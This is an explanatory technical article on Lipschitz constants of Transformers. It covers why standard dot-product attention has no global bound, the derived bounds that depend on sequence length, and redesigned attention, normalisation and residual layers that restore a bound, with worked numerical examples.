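# Lipschitz-continuous Transformers and their approximation guarantees

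## Lipschitz constants and the parts of a Transformer

A Transformer, the neural-network architecture behind today's language models, is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. The smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Standard Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but researchers have recently redesigned the parts of the architecture so that one exists. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) proved the first theorem about which functions such a redesigned Transformer can still approximate.

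Much of the interest in Lipschitz constants comes from safety. A trained network may classify one image correctly but misclassify a copy altered too slightly for a person to notice. Testing can find some of these adversarial examples but cannot show that none remain. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant applies to every input, and for a classifier it gives a certified radius, a size of input change below which the answer provably cannot change. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, list robotic control and some AI safety protocols among the possible uses. Low sensitivity does not guarantee good behaviour, since a network that gives the same wrong answer to every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

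### The definition, in one variable

A function f is Lipschitz-continuous if there is a number K such that, for every two inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖.

The double bars denote length, which for single numbers is the absolute value. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K that satisfies the inequality. If it is at most 1, the function never increases distances and is called 1-Lipschitz, or nonexpansive.

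The function 2x has the Lipschitz constant 2. The function exp(x) has none on the whole line, because it rises by about 1.7 times exp(x) between x and x + 1, which exceeds any fixed K when x is large enough. The function x² has none on the whole line either, but it does have one on any bounded interval. Since y² − x² = (y + x)(y − x), the distance between two outputs is |x + y| times the distance between the inputs, and |x + y| is never more than 6 on the interval from −3 to 3. Any function with a continuous derivative, such as x², is Lipschitz-continuous on a closed and bounded interval. Some other functions are not, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives the example of √|x|, which becomes arbitrarily steep near zero.

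### Norms, Jacobians and the spectral norm

The Lipschitz constant of a function of many coordinates depends on the norm used to measure distance. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, and the maximum norm is the largest coordinate in absolute value. The function that adds up d coordinates has the constant √d in the Euclidean norm and d in the maximum norm, so for 10,000 coordinates the constants differ by a factor of 100. There is no standard norm in work on Transformers. Furuya and colleagues use the Euclidean norm of a single token's vector, whereas Newhouse and colleagues take the root-mean-square size of each token's vector and use the largest over all positions, so one cannot compare their Lipschitz constants directly.

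For a function of many variables, the Jacobian replaces the slope. It is the matrix of all the partial derivatives at a point where the function is differentiable, and it describes the function's behaviour near that point as a linear map. The function's steepness there is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any vector. This factor is called the matrix's spectral norm, and it equals the largest singular value. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse whose longest half-axis is 3, so its spectral norm is 3.

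The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on the whole space, in the Euclidean norm, is the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over all inputs. A linear map has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its matrix. A function has no Lipschitz constant if the spectral norm of its Jacobian grows without bound along some sequence of inputs.

Estimating a spectral norm takes little compute. The usual method, power iteration, multiplies a random vector alternately by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the error after T rounds as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values, so convergence is slow only when the two are nearly equal.

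### Why the product of the layers' constants overshoots

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 5 and the next by at most a factor of 3, applying both stretches them by at most a factor of 15. In general, the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the functions' constants, and the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. A plain neural network alternates matrices with a fixed nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1. The product of the matrices' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's constant. Such a bound, computed from the weights, is called a certified bound, and it always holds but may be far above the true constant.

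A network with two inputs and three layers is enough to see the gap:

- Layer one multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and a ReLU follows.
- Layer two multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10, and a ReLU follows.
- Layer three adds the two coordinates.

The spectral norms are 10, 10 and √2, so their product bounds the network's Lipschitz constant at about 141. The layers take a positive input (x₁, x₂) to (10x₁, 0.1x₂), then back to (x₁, x₂), and finally to x₁ + x₂. For general inputs the network computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). Its steepest gradient is (1, 1), so the true constant is √2, or about 1.41, a hundredth of the bound. The first two layers each stretch one direction tenfold, but the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches.

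Trained networks show the same effect. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained small ReLU networks with only two inputs, few enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. With four layers, the product of spectral norms was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search gave about 17. Their refined method, SeqLip, accounts for how the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. It lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463, still more than a hundred times the grid-search value. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was about 36 million and the refined estimate about 5 million. Nobody could check those figures against the true constant, because grid search is infeasible with so many inputs.

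Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own Jacobian. Finding the Jacobian with the largest norm includes, as a special case, the NP-hard problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube.

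Later papers show that the problem remains hard in most special cases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the hardness to every p-norm (the family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms). It also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better than enumerating the network's linear pieces, whose number grows exponentially with the input dimension. For networks with three or more layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a constant factor is NP-hard. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) showed that the problem is hard for deep networks even with a single input variable, ruling out efficient approximation to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5 percent. Convexity helps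 only in some norms. Froese and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for input-convex networks when distance is measured by the sum of absolute coordinates, but *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) established hardness for the Euclidean norm.

These results are a large part of the reason to design a network around a Lipschitz bound from the start. Training an ordinary network and measuring its Lipschitz constant afterwards is not feasible in general.

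### The parts of a Transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, 512 numbers long in the original, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each of which updates all of them. The two main parts of a block are an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

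Attention updates one token, the query, with a weighted average taken over a collection of tokens, the context. It uses three learned matrices, the query matrix Q, the key matrix K and the value matrix V. For a query x and context tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the score of token yⱼ is the dot product of Qx with Kyⱼ, divided by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of these two vectors:

sⱼ = ⟨Qx, Kyⱼ⟩ / √dₖ.

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total:

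pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average p₁Vy₁ + … + pₙVyₙ. In self-attention, the layer does this calculation once with each context token as the query. The original model ran eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combined their results with one more matrix.

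Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. This is because the scores multiply inputs by inputs, much as x² does. Softmax is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its constant is only 1/2, correcting an older figure of 1.

The feed-forward layer is a small network that acts on each token separately, so tokens interact only in the attention layer. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) starts from this separation to study attention by itself. In the original Transformer, one feed-forward matrix widens the vector from 512 to 2,048 numbers, a ReLU follows, and a second matrix brings it back to 512. By the composition rule, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the two matrices' spectral norms. Many later models use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, whose constant is about 1.13.

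Both layers have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so that x becomes x + layer(x). *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes this as each stage making only a mild change to the representation. By the sum rule, though, a layer with constant c gives a residual step with a constant of up to 1 + c. Newhouse and colleagues point out that this limit is attainable, since a layer that returns its input turns x into 2x. Twelve blocks contain 24 such steps, and if each has a constant of 2, the constants multiply to 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

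The remaining part is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. Vaswani and colleagues placed it after the residual addition. Others place it before each layer, as in the two-layer model that *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines. Normalisation stabilises training, but it divides by the spread of the vector's coordinates, so it can greatly magnify small differences when that spread is tiny. Newhouse and colleagues removed it from their models to help bound the Lipschitz constant.

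### Which constant, and how large

A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs, while a local one holds only for pairs inside a stated region. For example, 6 is a local Lipschitz constant for x² between −3 and 3. Attention has local constants, and Luo and colleagues collect several formulas for bounding them. These bounds grow with the size of the inputs and, in most cases, with the number of tokens. A local constant is enough if the inputs stay inside the region. In a deep network, however, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so one must track the region from layer to layer. Furuya and colleagues do this explicitly, because their feed-forward layer has a global constant but their attention layer has only a local one.

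The approximation theorems concern a Transformer's sensitivity to its input, which is different from its sensitivity to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sensitivity to the weights matters for stable training, for storing weights at lower precision and for privacy methods that add noise to the weights. Newhouse and colleagues stress that the two are linked, because a change to an early layer's weights alters what the later layers receive, and the later layers' input sensitivity limits how much that alteration can grow.

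Finally, a network can be Lipschitz-continuous without having a small, known constant. Newhouse and colleagues trained a Transformer of 145 million parameters with a certified bound of 10²⁶⁴ on its Lipschitz constant. The network is Lipschitz-continuous in the mathematical sense, but the bound is useless in practice because it allows a negligible change in the input to alter the output beyond recognition. The true constant is probably much lower, given how small the network's internal values stayed on real text, but nobody can certify that.

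A Lipschitz constant also means little without the scale of the outputs. Dividing every output of an L-Lipschitz classifier by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its answers. Furuya and colleagues rely on this rescaling when they treat the 1-Lipschitz case as nearly general. Rescaling does not make the classifier more robust, because it also shrinks the gaps between the scores of competing answers by a factor of L.

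### Three questions

Whether a Transformer can have a built-in bound and keep its power to approximate functions is really three questions.

Furuya and colleagues construct a Transformer block that obeys a Lipschitz bound for every setting of its weights that the design allows. Each of the block's two layers is a small gradient descent step on a convex function. The resulting network is 1-Lipschitz in the query for any fixed context, and its Lipschitz constant with respect to the context is finite but not necessarily small.

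No network with a bounded Lipschitz constant can approximate a function that violates the bound arbitrarily well. For example, the function 2x rises by 4 between −1 and 1, while a 1-Lipschitz function rises by at most 2, so the approximation must miss by at least 1 at one of the two ends. A particular design may also fail to approximate functions that obey the bound. A network that can only output constants, for instance, is 1-Lipschitz but useless. A universal approximation theorem rules out this failure for a stated class of functions by showing that some network in the family comes within any chosen error of each of them, everywhere on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

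A proof that suitable weights exist does not necessarily provide a practical way to find them through training, and the experiments so far are discouraging. When Newhouse and colleagues constrained their 145-million-parameter model to a Lipschitz bound of 10, it correctly predicted the next token of internet text 21 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the unconstrained baseline.

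## Why standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant under any p-norm, even when each token is a single number.

### The proof in one dimension

Let the tokens be numbers x₁, …, xₙ, and set the query, key and value weights to 1. When token i is the query, the score of token j is xᵢxⱼ, and the output is the weighted average m = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ. The proof computes how fast m changes when xᵢ changes and the other tokens stay fixed.

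With fixed weights, m would change at the rate pᵢ, which is at most 1. But the weights depend on xᵢ as well. A small increase in xᵢ raises the score of each other token in proportion to xⱼ, and softmax then changes that token's weight at the rate pⱼ(xⱼ − m). Tokens above the current average gain weight and tokens below it lose weight. Multiplying each rate by xⱼ and adding them up gives the effect on the output:

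Σ pⱼxⱼ(xⱼ − m) = Σ pⱼxⱼ² − m².

The right-hand side is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. There is one correction, because token i also attends to itself. Its own score is xᵢ², which rises twice as fast as the general rule allows for, and this adds pᵢxᵢ(xᵢ − m). The full slope is therefore

variance + pᵢ + pᵢxᵢ(xᵢ − m).

When xᵢ = 0, every score is zero whatever the other tokens are, so every weight is 1/n. The last term vanishes, and the slope is the ordinary variance of the n tokens plus 1/n. Since the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, the slope is unbounded.

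For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 200/3 and the slope at the first token is 67. Spreading the tokens ten times as far apart, to 0, 100 and −100, raises the variance to 20,000/3 and the slope to 6,667, about a hundred times as steep.

A finite step has a similar effect. If the first token moves from 0 to 0.01 while the others stay at 100 and −100, their scores become 1 and −1. The weight on 100 rises from a third to 0.67, the weight on −100 falls to 0.09, and the output moves from 0 to about 57.5. If the first token moves to 0.1, the output is almost 100 and the slope has dropped to about 0.5. The output stays within the range of the tokens, so it does not grow without bound as exp(x) does, but its jump becomes larger and more abrupt as the tokens spread out.

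### How general the argument is

For vector inputs, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and its entries can also be arbitrarily large. Using several heads does not help, since the layer only combines their outputs linearly.

Adding bias terms to the query and key vectors, as some models do, does not give attention a global Lipschitz bound. Kim and colleagues point out that one can usually choose a token whose query vector exactly cancels the query bias, which makes the weights uniform again. The key bias has no effect because it adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, also has no global bound, by the same argument with the zero token placed last.

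Kim and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. They adjusted the input to a trained attention layer to maximise the norm of the Jacobian, and the norm kept growing throughout the optimisation. They expect practical problems, such as unstable training, when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

For any fixed context, attention is still Lipschitz in the query alone, although no single constant works for all contexts. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that if all the context's tokens lie within a distance R of the origin, the covariance has a spectral norm of at most R². It reaches R² when the weight is split evenly between two opposite points at distance R. Let A = KᵀQ/√dₖ, which combines the query and key weights so that the score of y for the query x is yᵀAx. The Lipschitz constant in the query is then at most ‖V‖‖A‖R², where ‖·‖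 denotes the spectral norm.

### Bounded inputs and the length of the sequence

If every token lies within a distance R of the origin, dot-product attention does have a Lipschitz constant, and Castin and colleagues worked out how it depends on the number of tokens n when all of them may change at once. They measured distance by the square root of the sum of squares over all coordinates of all tokens. Their proof gives

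constant ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

The theorem in the body of the paper has 4n + 1 where the proof in the appendix gives n + 1. Either way, the bound grows like the square root of n, and like R² when R is large.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose that all n tokens attend almost entirely to one of them. If that token moves by a small distance δ, all n outputs move by about δ, so the combined change has length about √n δ. Castin and colleagues built inputs of this kind, with one token on its own and the other n − 1 together at a second point. With V equal to the identity matrix, they proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every n up to 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ is computed from the eigenvalues of A. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, γR² is roughly 100 to 1,000, which puts the limit on n above 10⁸⁶, far beyond any practical input length.

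This lower bound shows how the constant grows with length but not how it grows with R, since R² does not appear in it. The constant does grow like R² in Kim and colleagues' configuration with a token at zero, but such inputs are exceptional. Castin and colleagues scaled a fixed set of tokens by an ever larger factor and found that, except for a set of configurations with zero volume, the local constant eventually stays below about ‖V‖√n. This happens because each token ends up attending to exactly one other, so the covariance vanishes. They call this an oversimplified picture of real attention, in which a token usually attends to several others. Their bound also covers only typical inputs, whereas an adversary would look for the exceptional ones.

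Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant directly, by power iteration on the Jacobian. They fed passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles through BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2. The constant grew roughly like the fourth root of the number of tokens n. On adversarial inputs it grew like the square root, as the theory predicts for the worst case. In pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than the square root. They traced this to the model's learned position vectors, which make the size of the tokens depend on the length of the text, so that R was not constant. The texts were very short by current standards, and the fourth-root rate may not hold for long ones.

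### Very long sequences and masked attention

A bound that grows with n becomes useless if n can be arbitrarily large. For that case Castin and colleagues give a second bound, based on earlier calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, which treats the context as a probability distribution instead of a list:

constant ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

This bound does not depend on the sequence length, but it grows exponentially with R². Suppose ‖V‖ = 1. If ‖A‖R² = 1, the bound is about 30 and becomes smaller than the square-root bound at 146 tokens. If ‖A‖R² = 100, it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹, while the square-root bound for 1,000 tokens is about 5,500. A better proof could not remove the exponential, because Castin and colleagues found inputs for which the Lipschitz constant grows like R² times an exponential of R². These inputs again set one token against a very large number of others. They need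 about exp(2γR²) tokens, far more than any real text contains.

Models that generate text use masked attention, and Castin and colleagues were the first to study its Lipschitz constant. The square-root bound holds for masked attention with the same formula. The length-free bound does too, but it needs a new definition of distance. An ordinary distance between distributions ignores order, so it could match the third word of one text with the ninth word of another. Castin and colleagues therefore attached a position to each token and compared only tokens at the same position.

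### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bounds so far depend on the sizes of the inputs and weight matrices, but not on how attention is distributed over the tokens. This distribution matters because the covariance is small when nearly all the weight falls on one token. The Jacobian of softmax is also small in that case. At the weights p, it is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and for two tokens with weights 1 − ε and ε its spectral norm is 2ε(1 − ε), which is 1/2 for an even split and about 0.02 for a split of 99 to 1. With more tokens the maximum is still 1/2, reached when two tokens share all the weight equally, and Nair proved that softmax has this Lipschitz constant in every p-norm. If the weight is spread evenly over n tokens, the norm is only 1/n.

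Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, built this into a bound on the slope of attention at a given input X:

slope ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ s).

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, P is the matrix of all attention weights, and s is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over all queries. For each query, this norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are that query's two largest attention weights, so s can be estimated quickly. On attention maps from ViT-L, a large image classifier, this bound was off by 3.5 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the best earlier bound.

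The new bound can grow linearly with n, which is faster than the square root in the earlier bound. But in ViT-L, which divides an image into 196 tokens, it was tighter than the earlier bounds across all heads and layers because s was so small. Yudin and colleagues also improved the square-root bound to ‖V‖√n(1 + 2‖A‖R²). This is always tighter than the bound in Castin and colleagues' theorem as printed, but it is tighter than the version in their appendix only when ‖A‖R² is below about 0.45, far less than its value in BERT or GPT-2.

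An example with tokens 0, 10 and −10 and all weights equal to 1 shows how much the bounds differ. The table includes an older bound by Hu and colleagues that grows with the square of the length, as listed in the survey by Luo and colleagues.

| Quantity | Valid for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact norm of the Jacobian | this input | 67 |
| Yudin and colleagues, using the attention weights | this input | 134 |
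| Castin and colleagues, from the appendix | any three tokens between −10 and 10 | 346 |
| Yudin and colleagues, square-root bound | any three tokens between −10 and 10 | 348 |
| Hu and colleagues | this input | 4,800 |
| Length-free bound | any number of tokens between −10 and 10 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

The bound of 134 holds at only one input, and the attention weights can change quickly nearby. This matters for safety because a certified radius needs a bound that holds throughout a neighbourhood. Getting such a bound would also require limiting how much s can grow within that neighbourhood.

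Yudin and colleagues used their formula mainly for training. Their regulariser, JaSMin, adds a penalty to the training loss that increases with the logarithm of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) at each head's worst query. The penalty pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread. They fine-tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and attacked it by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. Accuracy rose from 27.5 to 32.6 percent under a standard gradient-based attack, and from 2.1 to 3.6 percent under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1 to 88.8 percent. A milder variant of the penalty did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images but brought smaller gains under attack.

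The regulariser lowered the measured slope of the whole network, which appears to support the theory. But the classifier still got 96 of 100 attacked images wrong, so it is not robust. The gradients of the query and key weights also contain the factor s, so they shrink as attention approaches either extreme, which hinders training.

### Does layer normalisation make the problem harmless?

Layer normalisation keeps the tokens in a trained Transformer bounded, so one could argue that a theorem about unbounded inputs is irrelevant. Castin and colleagues give this argument some support, noting that after layer normalisation every token lies on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the layer's learned parameters. In a model with 768 coordinates per token, a gain of 1 and no shift, each token has length √768, or about 27.7. The square-root bound then applies with R equal to this length.

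Kim and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. The first was that each layer's inputs lie in a different bounded set, which depends on the weights of the layers before it. Normalisation largely solves this problem because it resets R at every layer. The second reply was that the constant may be too large to be useful.

The size depends partly on the normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's coordinates. If a token has two coordinates, t and −t, exact normalisation turns it into (1, −1) when t is positive and (−1, 1) when t is negative. The output jumps as t passes through zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Implementations add a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root. The first output coordinate is then t/√(t² + ε), whose slope at zero is 1/√ε. In general, layer normalisation with gain g has a constant of at most |g|/√ε, which is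 about 316 for a gain of 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) uses this result to bound whole attention blocks.

The same ε also makes the zero token possible again, because normalisation now maps a token to zero when all its coordinates are equal. Suppose two other tokens are at opposite points at distance 27.7 from the origin, and let A and V be identity matrices. By the formula from the proof, the slope of attention at the zero token is two thirds of 768 plus a third, or about 512. The slope of the normalisation there is 316, so the product is about 162,000. The upper bounds for the two steps multiply to about 841,000, so the true constant for three tokens lies between these two figures. For 1,000 tokens, the upper bound for one head in one layer is about 13 million. Setting A to the identity does not exaggerate the problem,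 since measurements in BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖R² is at least in the hundreds there as well.

The objection is therefore correct that a constant can exist. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) finds a finite constant for each component if the sequence length is fixed, the inputs to attention are bounded and ε is positive. A Transformer that normalises before every attention layer, as most now do, meets these conditions and has a global Lipschitz constant at any fixed length. The original design normalises only after the residual addition, so its first attention layer receives unnormalised vectors, and the proof of Kim and colleagues applies directly to that layer.

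The problem still matters because a guarantee for every input has to cover a token with equal coordinates, even though such a token may never occur in ordinary use and the local slopes on ordinary text are probably far smaller than 162,000. A bound in the hundreds of thousands per layer certifies almost nothing once the bounds for several layers are multiplied together.

Where the Lipschitz constant of attention is finite, dividing the layer's output by an upper bound on that constant makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. Castin and colleagues consider this promising for image models, where the number of tokens is fixed. For text of varying length, they would have to divide by a bound that does not depend on length, and they expect a dramatic loss of expressive power on short sequences. Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention score, replacing the dot product with a squared distance.

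## Attention, residual and weight designs that restore a bound

Lipschitz-continuous attention has to limit the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, either by giving distant tokens less weight or by keeping the vectors short. The residual connections and weight matrices also need limits, because a 1-Lipschitz attention layer does not by itself bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

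### L2 attention

In the L2 attention of Kim and colleagues, which takes weight away from distant tokens, token j's score for query i is

sᵢⱼ = −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / √dₖ.

Softmax turns the scores into weights as before. If the tokens are single numbers and all weight matrices equal 1, the slope of token i's output with respect to xᵢ is 2 × variance + pᵢ. The variance can no longer become large, because distant tokens get very little weight. A token's distance to itself is zero, which gives it the highest possible score, and a token at distance r gets only exp(−r²) times as much weight. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, dot-product attention had a slope of 67 at the first token. L2 attention gives the other two tokens weights of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the slope is almost exactly 1.

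The variance is largest when the other tokens are at an intermediate distance, far enough away to add variance but close enough to keep some attention weight. Kim and colleagues proved that the variance is at most c, where c solves c·exp(c + 1) = n − 1 and n is the number of tokens. This c is about 0.46 for 3 tokens, 4.4 for 1,000 and 10.5 for a million, and it grows slightly more slowly than log n.

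The proof requires the query and key matrices to be equal. Suppose the query weight is 1, the key weight is 2, and the tokens are t and 0. The first token's query is t and the two keys are 2t and 0. Both keys are at distance t from the query, so each token gets half the weight, however large t is. If the second token moves slightly, the first token's output moves about t² times as far, or 99.5 times as far for t = 10. Kim and colleagues showed that the same problem arises whenever the two matrices differ and the key matrix has full rank. Making the matrices equal removes the problem because each token's key then equals its query.

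The query must also belong to its own context, as it does in self-attention. If a query at 0 attends only to tokens at t and −t, their weights are equal again and the slope is 2t².

With vector tokens, the layer needs one more change. Q maps a long vector to a shorter one, so tokens can lie arbitrarily far apart in the directions Q ignores without affecting the scores. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply each head's output by QᵀQ/√dₖ, which removes those directions. A head can then pass on only the information that it also uses to compare tokens. The value matrix that follows cannot restore the rest, though Kim and colleagues see little harm in the multiplication because this matrix is free.

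Tying the matrices also restricts what attention can do. Each token's score with itself is always the highest, so it cannot give another token more weight than it gives itself. A tied L2 head therefore cannot attend mainly to the word before each word, as a head in an ordinary Transformer can. In Kim and colleagues' small language models, however, tying reduced performance only slightly.

If the weight matrices have spectral norm 1, the bound for one head in the Euclidean norm is √n(4c + 1)/√dₖ, which is about 74 for 1,000 tokens and dₖ = 64. This bound grows like √n log n. In the maximum norm, which measures the largest change rather than the combined change, the bound grows only like log n. Kim and colleagues searched for steep inputs with 100 to 1,000 single-number tokens and found slopes that grew at about the same rate as the maximum-norm bound. The logarithmic growth therefore seems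 right, although the constant factor may be too large.

L2 attention needs hardly any extra computation. A five-layer model took 108 seconds per pass through the training data with L2 attention and 110 seconds with dot-product attention.

### Scaled cosine attention

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, kept the dot product but limited the length of the vectors. They replace every query, key and value vector u with

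u / √(‖u‖² + ε),

which is always shorter than 1. The score is the dot product of the new query and key, multiplied by a number τ, so it lies between −τ and τ. Since the values lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, their variance is at most 1. In exchange, length no longer carries information. A token cannot attract more attention or contribute more to the average by having a longer vector.

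This design moves the steepness from the scores to the normalisation, which magnifies small differences near the zero vector by up to 1/√ε. For one head, with an overall output scale ν, Qi and colleagues proved that

constant ≤ (2ν/√ε) [(n − 1)τ(n‖K‖ + ‖Q‖) + n‖V‖].

For n = 128 tokens, τ = 12, ν = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 390 million. Luo and colleagues point out that it grows like n², so no single value holds for sequences of every length. The quadratic growth comes from the proof rather than the design. The normalised vectors lie in a ball of fixed radius, where the bound of Castin and colleagues for dot-product attention grows only like √n.

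The number ε has to be positive because exact normalisation is discontinuous at zero. Newhouse and colleagues found that the official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0, which may rule out any finite bound. They used 10⁻⁶ in their own version and calculated a bound of about 10¹³⁰ for the trained network. But they substituted the head dimension, 128, for the number of tokens in the theorem, so their bound covers only sequences of up to 128 tokens.

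LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's D coordinates and multiplies by D/(D − 1), but does not divide by their standard deviation. Its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), or 1.0013 for 768 coordinates, compared with about 316 for layer normalisation with ε = 10⁻⁵. But CenterNorm does not rescale tokens to a standard size, so they may grow from layer to layer.

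### Dividing by d

In *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a smaller change, dividing the dot product of query and key by their dimension d instead of the standard √d. They measure a vector by the root-mean-square (RMS) size of its coordinates, so a vector of size 1 has Euclidean length √d, and the dot product of two such vectors can be as large as d. The standard scaling suits random vectors but allows a score of up to √d when query and key point the same way, whereas dividing by d limits the score to 1.

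They proved that attention is then 1-Lipschitz as a function of the queries, keys and values, provided that all of these have size at most 1. The same token supplies a query, a key and a value, and a change to the token can alter all three, so they also multiply the layer's output by 1/3. Newhouse and colleagues extended the theorem to vectors of any size:

constant ≤ max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

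where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest sizes of any query, key and value. For vectors of size 10, the bound is 100. It does not depend on the number of tokens, because both papers measure a change to a sequence by the largest change to any one token, and each output is a weighted average.

The proof splits the change in the output into two parts. The first comes from changes in the values at fixed weights, and averaging cannot enlarge it. The second comes from changes in the weights and corresponds to the variance term. The design keeps this second part small only while the inputs are small, so the constant of 1 depends on the condition on their size.

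With inputs of size at most 1, the scores lie between −1 and 1, so no attention weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another. In a context of 1,000 tokens, no token can receive more than about 0.7 percent of the attention, so a head cannot single out one word. To sharpen its attention, the network needs larger queries and keys or a larger score scale, and with either change the Lipschitz constant is no longer bounded by 1. This may be one reason why Newhouse and colleagues had to allow larger weights to reach good accuracy.

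Another option is to remove attention, as in LipNeXt, an image model described in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026). LipNeXt multiplies each position's vector by an orthogonal matrix, shifts the results to neighbouring positions and multiplies by the matrix's transpose. Each step preserves distances, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole operation is exactly 1. But the shifts are fixed in advance, so which positions exchange information cannot depend on the image's content.

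### Residual connections

Because a residual connection adds the identity matrix to the block's Jacobian, 24 connections allow a factor of about 17 million even if every block is 1-Lipschitz. Large and colleagues replaced the sum x + block(x) with a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x),

where N is the number of residual connections. By the sum rule, its constant is at most 1 + (c − 1)/N. If each block is 1-Lipschitz, the bound for the whole stack stays at 1 for any depth.

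If each block has a constant of 2, 24 connections allow a factor of (25/24)²⁴, or about 2.7, and the factor stays below e at any depth. The bound is much looser for larger constants. Across 24 connections, the factor can reach about 2,100 if each block has a constant of 10, and about 10¹⁷ if each has a constant of 100.

The average also limits how much the network can do in a single step, since with 24 connections each block contributes only a 24th of the new vector. The direct path multiplies the original input by 23/24 at each connection, so the input's weight after the last one is (23/24)²⁴, or about 36 percent.

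LipsFormer instead computes x + α·block(x), with a learned α for each coordinate that starts at 0.1 or 0.2. Because x is not scaled down, the bound still grows with depth. With 1-Lipschitz blocks and α = 0.2, the bound is about 79 after 24 residual connections. Qi and colleagues proved that if α = 1/N, the network's bound is at most exp(κ), where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any block. This is useful only when κ is small, and their theorem for attention allows a κ in the hundreds of millions.

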